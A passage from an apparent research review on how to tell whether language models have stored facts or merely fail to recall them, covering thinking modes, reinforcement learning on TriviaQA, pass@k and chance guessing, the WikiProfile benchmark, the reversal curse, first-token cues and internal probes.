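Thinking made a large difference to the two middle-sized models and very little to the smallest, the opposite of the pattern in Gekhman and colleagues' three models. The cue added an average of 0.8 points across TriviaQA and Natural Questions. On mathematics problems, it slightly lowered the scores of three models. Ma and Hewitt take this as a sign that the models already think well about mathematics but not about facts. GPT-5.2 doesn't fit this explanation, because the cue helped it at least as much in mathematics as on factual questions.

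They then trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning. The model answered each question several times, a program scored the answers, and training made the high-scoring ones more probable. An answer that exactly matched the answer key earned 1 point, and a longer answer containing the right name earned half a point. The program did not score the content of the thinking.

The researchers graded the replies both by exact match and by a more lenient method, in which another model extracts the single final answer from each reply and a program checks whether that answer contains the right name.

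| Test set | Exact match, before and after | Lenient grader, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5% → 63.6% | 60.1% → 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 6.0% → 18.2% | 30.7% → 34.9% |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 7.5% → 17.0% | 25.5% → 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 1.8% → 3.3% | 3.5% → 4.1% |

On TriviaQA, exact match rose by 27.1 points, but the lenient score rose by only 9.9. Roughly 17 points of the exact-match gain therefore came from writing answers in the required form, which the reward explicitly encouraged. Adding the cue after training lowered exact match by 1.5 points and raised the lenient score by 0.6.

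### Better recall or better guessing

The remaining 9.9 points could reflect better recall, better guessing or new knowledge. New knowledge is possible because TriviaQA's training and test questions overlap, as Lewis and colleagues found. The gains on the other three sets are less open to this objection, but they are smaller, and the lenient gain on SimpleQA could easily be chance.

The model's thinking shows little sign of a better method after training. Its average length on TriviaQA rose slightly, from 94 to 107 tokens, but Ma and Hewitt say that the trained model sometimes seems just to guess more accurately. Before training, the model attributed *Plain Tales from the Hills* to "Abdul Hamid" after some back and forth, whereas afterwards it immediately named Rudyard Kipling. Asked which country has the Manuel M. Torres Dam, the trained model went through Mexico, Venezuela, Vietnam and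 Colombia before correctly settling on Mexico. It also mentioned the right river and state, so it had probably stored something about the dam, but its answer was far from certain.

Reinforcement learning can also raise scores without thinking. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer directly, and removed test questions about any fact that appeared in training. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions and from 63.5% to 69.9% on TriviaQA. None of the three models improved meaningfully on SimpleQA.

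On Natural Questions, the trained models did as well with one or two samples as the untrained ones did with 16 to 32, and by 256 samples the gap had narrowed substantially. Yang and colleagues conclude that training makes stored facts easier to retrieve. Training also led to correct answers on 6–13% of the questions for which the untrained model had produced none in 128 samples. The untrained model could probably have produced some of those answers with more samples, since an answer with a 1% chance per sample has a 28% chance of not appearing in 128.

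Better guessing could produce similar results. Training on thousands of questions from one set can teach a model what kind of answer that set expects, such as a year instead of a full date, and which candidates to try first. Removing facts from the test that also appear in the training questions doesn't prevent this. Simple predictors like those Zhong and colleagues used to identify easy facts would be a useful control.

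### What pass@k measures

With enough tries, a model can get a correct answer by luck. If it guesses evenly among 50 candidates, it has a 2% chance on each try and an 87% chance of being right at least once in 100. The number of plausible answers therefore matters a great deal:

| Equally likely candidates | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 65% | Almost 100% |
| 50 | 2% | 18% | 87% |
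| 365 | 0.3% | 3% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

*Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2024) compared models with a baseline that uses only the relation a question is about. The baseline's k guesses are the k most common answers to training questions about that relation. On 128 questions from all 24 relations in EntityQuestions, the baseline came to outscore all four models as k rose towards 1,000.

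The guesser never repeats an answer, which gives it an advantage over a model that may give the same wrong answer hundreds of times. The guesser's success makes a high pass@1000 on such a set poor evidence of knowledge, though the models' correct answers weren't necessarily guesses. The usual correction for chance works here too, with the guesser's pass@k as the rate of lucky guesses.

The results depended on the relation. Gemini Flash scored lower than the guesser on the position an athlete plays, for which the training questions had only 52 different answers, but higher on people's spouses and children, for which they had thousands. Spouses are one of the four relations that Gekhman and colleagues used, so luck probably explains little of that result. It could explain more of their result on record labels, because a few large companies represent many musicians. SimpleQA Verified includes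 questions like the one about Pennington, for which only a few dozen years are plausible answers.

Comparing the same model with thinking on and off doesn't fully remove the effect of lucky guesses. If thinking makes the answers more varied, the model tries more candidates in 100 samples and guesses correctly by chance more often. The gains at pass@1 are therefore better evidence of improved recall than the wider gaps at large k, because variety alone doesn't help a model that answers once.

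A stricter measure counts how often the model is right. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, define Cover@τ as the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least a fraction τ of its samples. They show that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weights

k × (1 − τ)^(k − 1).

At k = 100, 87% of the weight in pass@k falls on success-rate thresholds (τ) below 2%, so the score mostly reflects whether the model is ever right. On one set of mathematics problems with only 30 possible answers, an untrained model reached a perfect pass@k after about 8,000 tries, but its Cover@τ dropped sharply once τ reached 2.5%.

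Dragoi and colleagues tested only mathematics, but the measure would suit facts too. A model guessing evenly among 50 candidates would get ten or more of 100 samples right less than once in 10,000 questions, so a threshold of 10% would exclude nearly all such luck. It would not exclude a consistent guess, such as always inferring a person's native language from their name. It would also miss facts that a model has stored but rarely produces. (*Inside-Out* found some answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples, although the model's internal activity favoured them.)

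Pass@k overstates the accuracy a user would get, because picking the correct sample requires the answer key. A user without the key could take the most common answer, but that helps much less. Zhao and colleagues found that a majority vote over 15 samples left o3-mini's accuracy unchanged and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by about 4 points on SimpleQA.

### When thinking doesn't help

Thinking also changes how often a model declines to answer. Zhao and colleagues asked models 800 SimpleQA questions and told the three models in the table below to answer only when sure. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

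| Model | Thinking | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 20.1% | 24.5% | 55.4% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | On | 41.4% | 14.9% | 43.7% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 12.6% | 29.1% | 58.3% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 22.4% | 48.1% | 29.5% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 3.8% | 77.1% | 19.1% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 3.3% | 30.0% | 66.7% | 10% |

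With thinking, GPT-5 got more answers right and fewer wrong, as we would expect from better recall. Much of Gemini's gain came from attempting more questions. Qwen3-8B declined to answer far more often and so avoided many wrong answers. Its accuracy fell, but only by about four questions out of 800. A tester who reported only accuracy would miss the drop in wrong answers and conclude that thinking had not helped Qwen3-8B.

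Thinking may also help only models that were trained to do it. *From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompting Qwen2.5-7B to reason first slightly lowered its scores on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA. Thinking raised the TriviaQA score of Qwen3-8B, which was trained to think, from 50.9% to 60.1%. The prompts included a few retrieved facts, none containing the answer, so these scores are not strictly closed-book.

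Letting a model think for longer usually adds little to its accuracy. Zhao and colleagues varied the length of thinking in 14 models and found no consistent gain in accuracy for most of them. OpenAI's o4-mini generated over eight times as much text with almost no change in accuracy. On SimpleQA, longer thinking raised GPT-OSS-20B's share of wrong answers by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer. In one example, the model's reasoning first dated an event to "maybe in 2005", then added invented supporting details until it described itself as "fairly sure" of the year, which was wrong.

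They also give a theoretical reason for the limit. Thinking draws only on the question and the weights, so the final answer cannot contain more information about an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, than the weights do. If the weights contain none, the model can only guess, however long it thinks. But this doesn't tell a tester which facts the weights contain, and a model can sometimes work out a fact it never learned from others that it did. (Calderon and colleagues estimate how many encoded facts thinking recovers, and thinking also affects attempts to infer a model's size from its score. Later sections cover both.)

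## Telling a missing fact from a fact the model fails to recall

When thinking turns a wrong answer into a right one, the model probably had the fact in its weights. If the answer is still wrong after thinking, the fact may be missing, or the model may still be failing to recall it. To tell which, the tester needs a test of storage that is easier than an ordinary question but doesn't give the answer away.

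Calderon and colleagues designed WikiProfile to distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it fails to recall. If a model learned a fact from a Wikipedia article, it should produce the fact most easily when given the article's text up to the point where the fact appears. A model that completes the passage correctly but fails a plain question about the fact has presumably stored the fact and failed to recall it.

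### How WikiProfile classifies a fact

The facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. A program built on Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out names, dates and other details that seemed hard to guess, wrote questions about them, and used web search to discard questions with more than one possible answer. This left 2,150 facts with ten questions each.

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The article mentions Love and Money before Paterson. A direct question follows that order, naming Love and Money and asking for the bassist, while a reverse question names Paterson and asks for the band.

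The model answers each question eight times, and a grader labels the answers. The question's grade is

g = correct / (correct + incorrect),

which leaves out answers that are only partly right or that the grader can't judge. Two rules then apply:

- The model encodes the fact if g is above 0.5 on at least one of two questions that include the passage, with thinking off.
- The model knows the fact if g is above 0.5 on all four questions without the passage (two direct and two reverse).

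The other four questions are multiple-choice versions of the direct and reverse ones and play no part in these rules. Here is how a model might do on the Love and Money fact, with invented results:

| Question | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the passage, which stops just before Paterson's name | 7 of 8 right, g = 0.88 | Not used |
| Read the passage, then say who the bassist was | 8 of 8 right, g = 1.00 | Not used |
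| Direct, in the article's wording | 7 of 8 right, g = 0.88 | 8 of 8 right, g = 1.00 |
| Direct, in everyday wording | 6 of 8 right, g = 0.75 | 8 of 8 right, g = 1.00 |
| Reverse, in the article's wording | 3 right, 4 wrong, 1 unclear, g = 0.43 | 7 of 8 right, g = 0.88 |
| Reverse, in everyday wording | 5 of 8 right, g = 0.63 | 6 of 8 right, g = 0.75 |

The model encodes this fact. It doesn't know it with thinking off, because it fails one of the four questions, but it does with thinking on. The fact therefore gets the second of five profiles:

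| Profile | Encoded | Known with thinking off | Known with thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Yes or no |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure even with thinking | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

In principle, a model with thinking off could also know a fact that it does not encode. This happened for at most 0.5% of facts in any model, and Calderon and colleagues treat these cases as noise.

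### Results for 13 models

The table shows eight of the 13 models, and each figure is a percentage of all facts. The Gemma models are open-weight models from Google with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

| Model | Encoded | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure even with thinking | Encoding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
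| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 35.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode 98% and 95% of the facts. With thinking off, they fail to recall 26% and 34% of all facts despite encoding them, and thinking reduces this to 11% and 12%. Even for GPT-5.2, which encodes slightly less, more than 70% of the facts it fails to answer correctly with thinking on are encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall now limits the leading models more than storage does.

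In the Gemma series, larger models directly recall a much greater share of the facts they encode. The share is 6% in the smallest model and 24%, 37% and 47% in the larger ones. The researchers also conclude from this series that a larger model stores more facts but doesn't necessarily get better at recalling them. The share of all facts in the recall-failure column does rise from 13% to about 30%, but the larger models encode far more facts, so there are more they can fail to recall.

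Models have particular trouble recalling facts about little-known subjects. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed, a gap of 5 points. Among the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% from the most-viewed, a gap of 21 points. Earlier research mostly attributed errors on rare facts to a lack of storage capacity, but these results suggest that leading models have stored many such facts.

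Thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for the least-viewed pages and 11.3 for the most-viewed. Across the models trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they didn't know with thinking off, but fewer than 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Calderon and colleagues take this difference as evidence that thinking mainly helps models recall stored facts.

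Some of these recoveries may be due to chance. Suppose a model always answers three of the four questions correctly and has a 50% chance of getting each answer to the fourth right. It will get a grade above 0.5 on the fourth question 36% of the time. If the fact fails with thinking off, it therefore has a 36% chance of passing on a second run even if thinking makes no difference. Repeating the run with thinking off would show how many facts pass by chance.

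Luck is unlikely to explain most of the gain, though. In nearly all the models trained to think, thinking also raised the share of questions they answered correctly almost every time. The Gemma models, which were only told to think step by step, more often gave at least one correct answer but became less consistent.

### One of two against four of four

The rule for encoding is much easier to satisfy than the rule for knowledge. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each question, with or without the passage, and that the results are independent. The rules would then count 99% of the facts as encoded (1 − 0.1²) but only 66% as known (0.9⁴). A third of the facts would look like recall failures even though the passage made no difference.

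GPT-5's figures of 95% and 62% are close to these. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encodes, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. This means it fails a single direct question for between 9% and 17% of encoded facts on average, depending on how often it fails both wordings of the same question. The four-question rule counts 35% of encoded facts as unrecalled, at least about twice as many as a tester would find by asking one direct question per fact.

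It matters whether a model recalls the same facts under both wordings, but the available tests don't show this. Calderon and colleagues compared the two wordings in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. But the tests compared overall success rates, so they could miss a model that recalls some facts only with the first wording and others only with the second. Elazar and colleagues, who found BERT very sensitive to phrasing, measured agreement fact by fact.

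The unequal rules can also produce a popularity gap like the one in WikiProfile. If a model passes each question 95% of the time for popular subjects and 85% for obscure ones, again independently, the encoding rates will be 99.8% and 97.8%, and the knowledge rates will be 81% and 52%. The same 10-point difference in difficulty would produce a 2-point gap in encoding and a 29-point gap in knowledge.

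Faulty questions also have an unequal effect. One bad question among the four is enough to make a known fact count as unknown, but a fact can still count as encoded if one of its two passage questions is bad. Calderon and colleagues removed the faulty facts they had found by hand, then checked 50 of the remaining facts that three of four leading models had got wrong. They found errors in three of the 50.

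The best evidence that the passages make a real difference comes from a stricter threshold. Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis with thresholds up to 0.99, at which every gradable answer to a question has to be correct, and the leading models still encoded nearly all the facts. Two chances alone would be unlikely to produce that result, so the unequal rules probably exaggerate the recall gap rather than create it.

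### What the passage and the choice of facts contribute

A passage could also help a model infer an answer it never stored. In one example from the instructions for the grader, the passage describes Nova Scotia as almost surrounded by water, but with a climate closer to a certain type. The answer is "continental", which a reader who knew nothing about Nova Scotia could work out from the "but".

Calderon and colleagues told the program to choose details that a reader could not guess from the passage, and they measured encoding with thinking off to discourage inference. The smallest Gemma model had an encoding rate of only 14%, which shows that a weak model can't guess most of the answers. This result doesn't show how well GPT-5 could guess, since a larger model is better at drawing conclusions from a text.

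The test lacks a control set of passages about facts the model can't have stored, such as events after its training ended. If GPT-5 completed 30% of these passages correctly, for example, a tester could use that figure to correct its encoding rate for guessing. Deeb and Roger similarly used invented birth years to check that retraining didn't teach a model the answers.

The 95–98% figure also applies only to facts that models were likely to have encoded. Calderon and colleagues deliberately chose such facts so that even small models would encode some. Wikipedia is a standard source of training text, and the opening paragraph of an article contains its most important facts, which other websites are likely to repeat. The search filter then removed facts on which sources gave several answers. Even the "rare" facts in WikiProfile are therefore well documented compared with a detail in a regional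 newspaper. GPT-5 answered only about half of the questions in SimpleQA Verified correctly, and we can't tell from WikiProfile how many of its errors were recall failures.

### The reversal curse

For 40–50% of the unknown facts, the larger models failed only the reverse questions. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) had already found that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that give B and ask for A.

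"The Reversal Curse" fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. Each fact had 30 paraphrases, all with the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, GPT-3 gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, it scored 50.0% in the trained order and zero in reverse, where it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. More paraphrases, more facts and other model sizes didn't improve recall in the reverse order.

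Models can readily infer that B is A when the prompt contains "A is B", so the effect is not a general inability to reason backwards.

Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded for 79%. They then asked it to name the child of each parent it had identified correctly. It succeeded for only 33%, even though one right answer in ten tries counted as success. For example, GPT-4 named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name him as her son. Berglund and colleagues call this evidence tentative because they couldn't see the training data. Training to protect people's privacy may also have led GPT-4 to decline some questions, although base models without that training showed the same pattern.

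In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to uneven word frequencies. Most things are mentioned rarely, so many facts may appear in only one order. Their remedy is to train on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping the words within names in their original order.

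The effect is much milder in WikiProfile. Among facts GPT-5 had encoded, the gap between direct and reverse questions was 9 points, and thinking narrowed it to 2. The direction of each question is based on the order in one Wikipedia passage, and other texts may well state the same fact in the opposite order.

In the multiple-choice versions, however, the reverse questions were easier than the direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues therefore describe the reversal curse as a recall problem. In their view, a model that picks Love and Money from a list of four bands has learned the link between Paterson and the band in both directions, even if it can't name the band unaided.

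There is another way to pass that question. An earlier experiment by Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned chat models on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities and tested them both with open questions and with four options. These are the results for Llama 3 8B when the question gave a description and asked for the name:

| Order in training | Open question (word overlap with the right answer) | Four options |
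|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description, then name | 86.1% | 31.4% |

Surprisingly, the model in the second row could usually produce the name unaided, yet did little better than chance (25%) at choosing it from a list. Lin and colleagues explain both rows by how models handle the options. When told to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, models usually started from a name in the question or options and recalled what they had learned about that person. A model trained with names first can check each option this way, but one trained with descriptions first can't get from a name to a description, so the list doesn't help and may even distract it.

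The same strategy would work on WikiProfile. Given four bands, a model can recall each one's bassist and choose Paterson's band. This uses only the link from band to bassist, which the direct questions already test. So success on the reverse multiple-choice question is good evidence that the model has stored the fact in some form, but not that it has stored a link from Paterson to the band. The narrower gap with thinking doesn't show that the model has stored this link either, because a thinking model could list Scottish bands and check their bassists one by one.

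If that backward link doesn't exist, better post-training may not be enough, and the developer may need to change the pretraining text, as Golovneva and colleagues did.

### Recognition as a sign of partial learning

A model that has learned a fact only weakly may also recognise the answer without being able to produce it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open-weight models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. After each pass through the training text, they asked the models to state each fact and to judge whether a proposed answer was right. The models learned to judge answers before they could produce them. For most models, the gap closed with further training.

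Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the original answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with real stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. They could neither state nor recognise the figures for events with little coverage, could only recognise them for events with more coverage, and could do both for the events with the most coverage.

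These results make the distinction between missing and unrecalled facts look less sharp. A fact that a model recognises but can't produce may be only partly learned, and the model may need to see it more often in training. Recognition can also be misleading. When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact's answer in the training text, the models produced only the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

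### Supplying the first token

A tester can give the model the beginning of the answer instead of a list of options. Psychologists use a similar method with people who have a word on the tip of the tongue, since hearing the first sound often lets them recall the whole word. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) adapted this method to language models in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. They start the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer, then let the model continue by greedy decoding.

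The study tested 16 open-weight models, from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and a third set of real search queries. It excluded single-token answers because the cue would have been the whole answer. The cue corrected between 22% and 49% of each model's errors, and at least 40% for 13 of the 16 models. For Llama 3.1 70B, it corrected 47% of the errors and made 4% of the previously correct answers wrong.

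Starting the reply with a random token lowered accuracy in every model, by 23 points on average. In checks on Llama 3.1, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy, and a generic opening phrase made no difference. Giving the first token of the correct answer helped in all seven languages tested, though less in Russian and Arabic. In Russian, that token is often a single letter, so it reveals less of the answer.

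The cue contains information that can help a model guess a fact it hasn't stored. If a question asks which city hosted the 1900 Olympics and the answer starts with "P", the model could guess Paris. Sok and colleagues addressed this with pairs of questions that had the same type of answer, such as a place or a person. They chose questions for which none of the model's likely first tokens could begin the correct answer. They tested each question once with its own correct first token and once with its partner's, and matched the two tokens by the probability the model had assigned them beforehand.

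Models followed the cue whether it was correct or wrong. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for 74% of the questions after the correct token and 78% after the wrong one. However, the four models in this test continued more confidently after the correct token than after the wrong one for 60–67% of the questions, against 50% by chance. A model that was only following the hint should not be more confident after the correct token.

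The models continued more confidently from the correct start in 60–67% of cases, modestly above the 50% expected by chance. If a model always did this when it recognised the correct start, and otherwise favoured a start at random, these figures would mean that it recognised only 20–33% of the correct starts. The true share could be higher, because a model might recognise a correct start without continuing more confidently, but many of the corrected errors on these difficult questions may still be informed guesses.

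Sok and colleagues also checked which errors the models could fix with step-by-step reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one right answer in 16 tries for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all errors. For the 70B model, the figures were 62% and 47%. The overlap suggests that the two methods often bring out the same stored facts, but it would also arise if some answers were easier to guess within 16 tries. Sok and colleagues treat one right answer in 16 as Calderon and colleagues' criterion for an encoded fact, but that criterion is stricter because it excludes step-by-step reasoning and requires most answers to be correct.

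The experiment helps show where in an answer models fail. Models were most uncertain at the first token, and their uncertainty there predicted errors nearly as well as their average uncertainty over the whole answer. The cue fixed about two-thirds of the errors in which the model had ranked the correct first token second to fifth, but less than a third of those in which it had ranked that token below the top thousand.

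### Words that models can describe but not name

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, used a stricter criterion for failure. They asked six open-weight models to name 1,503 English and 903 Chinese words from their definitions. A model failed on a word only if neither the word nor an acceptable alternative appeared in 21 attempts. The models failed on 15–29% of the English words and 57–72% of the Chinese ones.

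One definition described countries managing their international relations without input from others. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times. But it picked the correct word, "unilateralism", from four options in every order, and gave it 20 times out of 20 with the hint that the word begins with "u".

In most of the failures, as in this one, the model could recognise the word. In English, recognised words outnumbered unrecognised ones by 11 to 1. That ratio overstates what the models knew, because a model can choose the option that best fits the definition. When Xia and colleagues replaced the correct word with another that roughly fitted, the models chose the substitute 28–41% of the time.

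The main test therefore used first letters as hints, or first characters in Chinese. As a control, it included a second round of 20 attempts with no hint. WikiProfile's comparison of thinking on and off has no such control. The table shows how often the right word appeared at least once in 20 attempts.

| Second round | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
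| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

About one in nine of the English words that had never appeared in 21 attempts turned up in the next 20 without any help. Giving the model the correct first letter added another 50 points. The letter added about as much, 50.5 points, on the 330 English items, out of 640 checked, for which a majority of three human judges found a single right answer. This suggests that the letter did more than tell the model which of several fitting words to give. Telling the model to think step by step, without giving it the letter, added 31 points in English and 6 in Chinese over a second round of the same length.

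Giving a model the first letter of a word narrows its search as well as prompting its memory. To test the effect of the hint alone, Xia and colleagues gave the first letters of made-up words and of real words that were not the answer. The models produced the made-up word once in about 3,200 attempts. They produced the wrong real word fairly often, but the right word two to three times as often in English and up to twice as often in Chinese. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that a model could get these results by searching its vocabulary for a word that fits both the letter and the definition. To do so, the model would still need to have stored the word and something about its meaning, unless it could work out the meaning from the word's parts, as it might with "unilateralism".

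The result may not extend to other kinds of knowledge. On 300 non-vocabulary items, some of them arithmetic, the same kind of hint worked only 2.0% of the time. Sok and colleagues' much higher success on trivia does not directly contradict this, because they counted an item as failed after one wrong answer, while Xia and colleagues used only items that a model had missed 21 times. A first token can also reveal more than a first letter.

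Asking a model whether it lacks a fact or just can't recall it doesn't work. Xia and colleagues let models reply that they knew a word but couldn't retrieve it. After a failed attempt, models were about equally likely to give this reply whether or not they could recognise the word (odds ratio 1.06, where 1 means no relationship). How often a model gave it depended mostly on which company's model family it belonged to.

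## Reading knowledge from a model's internal activity

Asking a model whether it has stored a fact reveals little. With an open-weight model, researchers can instead use a small classifier, called an internal probe, to look for signs of the fact in the network's internal activity.

### How an internal probe works

A network processes text in layers. Each layer produces a vector of several thousand numbers for every token, known as a hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. To test an answer, researchers typically feed the model the question followed by the answer and record the hidden state h of the last token at one layer. The simplest probe then calculates

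p = σ(w · h + b),

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, b is a constant, and the function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The output p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the answer is correct.

Training adjusts w and b until p is high for answers labelled correct and low for the others, and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. A probe this small cannot store the answers to questions it was not trained on, so its success on new questions must come from information in the hidden states. That information may be the fact itself, or it may be a sign that the question is easy or that a name looks plausible.

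### Knowledge as a ranking

In *Inside-Out*, the 2025 study mentioned earlier, Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge so that they can measure it from a model's outputs and its hidden states in the same way. They collect correct and incorrect answers to a question, give each a score, and compare every correct answer with every incorrect one:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

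Suppose the question is the capital of Australia, and the scores are as follows.

| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Yes | 0.9 |
| Sydney | No | 0.6 |
| The city of Canberra | Yes | 0.5 |
| Melbourne | No | 0.3 |
| Perth | No | 0.1 |

Two correct and three incorrect answers make six pairs. "Canberra" ranks above all three incorrect answers, but "The city of Canberra" ranks above only Melbourne and Perth. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so K is 0.83. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise, so here it is 0.

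K depends on the scoring method. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if scores based on its internal activity give a higher average K than any scores based on its output probabilities. The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question, but they used only one wording to save computing time.

### Comparing the probe with the model's outputs

The study tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions from EntityQuestions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers collected each model's greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers. They added the correct answer from the dataset when it was missing, which happened for 64% of the questions.

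Another language model graded the answers. Exact matching would have missed 60–81% of the correct ones, depending on the relation.

The researchers compared the probe with three scores based on output probabilities:

- the probability of the whole answer
- the same probability adjusted for length
- the probability that the model judges the answer correct when asked to choose between "correct" and "incorrect", known as P(True).

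The four scoring methods gave very different results when Gemma was asked who makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, and BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma's sampled answers included "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses", the answer in the key. With those two correct answers and four incorrect ones, K was 0.38 for answer probability, 0.25 after adjusting for length, 0.63 for P(True) and 1 for the probe.

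In all 12 combinations of model and relation, the probe gave a higher average K than the best outside score, which was always P(True). The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a rise in K from, say, 0.5 to 0.7. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

### Correct answers the models never gave

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the correct answer, the probe ranked it above every wrong one in 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those the model had never answered correctly. If each question had 30 different wrong answers, a random ranking would put the correct answer first in about one in 31. The share of such cases was 7.2% of questions when the researchers also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%.

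Pass@k would miss these answers even at k = 1,000, although the model might produce some of them if it had the right context, such as the passages Calderon and colleagues used.

The probe can also choose among the sampled answers. Averaged over the three models, the results were:

| How the answer was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most common sample | 22.0% |
| Most probable sample | 22.3% |
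| Sample with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the correct answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

The probe improved on greedy decoding by 12% in relative terms, but by only 2.5 percentage points. Gemma had the largest gap in K, yet its accuracy rose by just one point. This can happen because K counts every pair of answers, while the choice of answer depends only on which one ranks first. The 32% can't be achieved in practice because someone would have to supply the correct answer.

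### Is the comparison fair?

The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 questions about the same four relations, whereas the outside scores required no training. They removed training questions that also appeared in the test, and for spouses they made sure that no person asked about in training was the answer to a test question. The probe therefore could not just memorise the test answers, but it could still learn what a correct answer about a record label tends to look like. A fairer comparison would train a second classifier on the same examples using only the outside scores and the text.

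The choice of wrong answers also puts answer probability at a disadvantage. The wrong answers are sampled from the model, so they tend to be probable, while a correct answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples must be improbable. This affects P(True) less because P(True) comes from a separate question about each answer.

P(True) also partly addresses the objection that recognising an answer is easier than producing one. P(True) and the probe both judge supplied answers, so this difference in difficulty cannot explain the gap between them. The objection still applies to the 9% of questions where the model never produced the answer. The probe's success on those questions shows that the hidden states help to identify the right answer from a list, which may require only part of the fact.

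A model may also store what it needs to recognise an answer separately from what it needs to produce one. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) followed individual facts through training and reports that facts learned for one task often fail to transfer to others. It also located different parameters that encode the same fact for different tasks. If so, the probe may rank answers correctly even when the model has not stored the fact in a form it can use to answer.

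### Difficulty and plausibility

Many other studies evaluate a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct example scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. As with K, guessing gives 0.5. But AUROC usually compares answers to different questions, so a probe can get a high AUROC by detecting which questions are easy.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, used one model's hidden states to predict whether a different model would answer a question correctly. This worked about as well as using the answering model's own states, probably because the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of the factual questions. When only one model was correct, the answering model's own states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. Some of the signal is therefore specific to the model, but an ordinary test mostly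 measures something that other models share.

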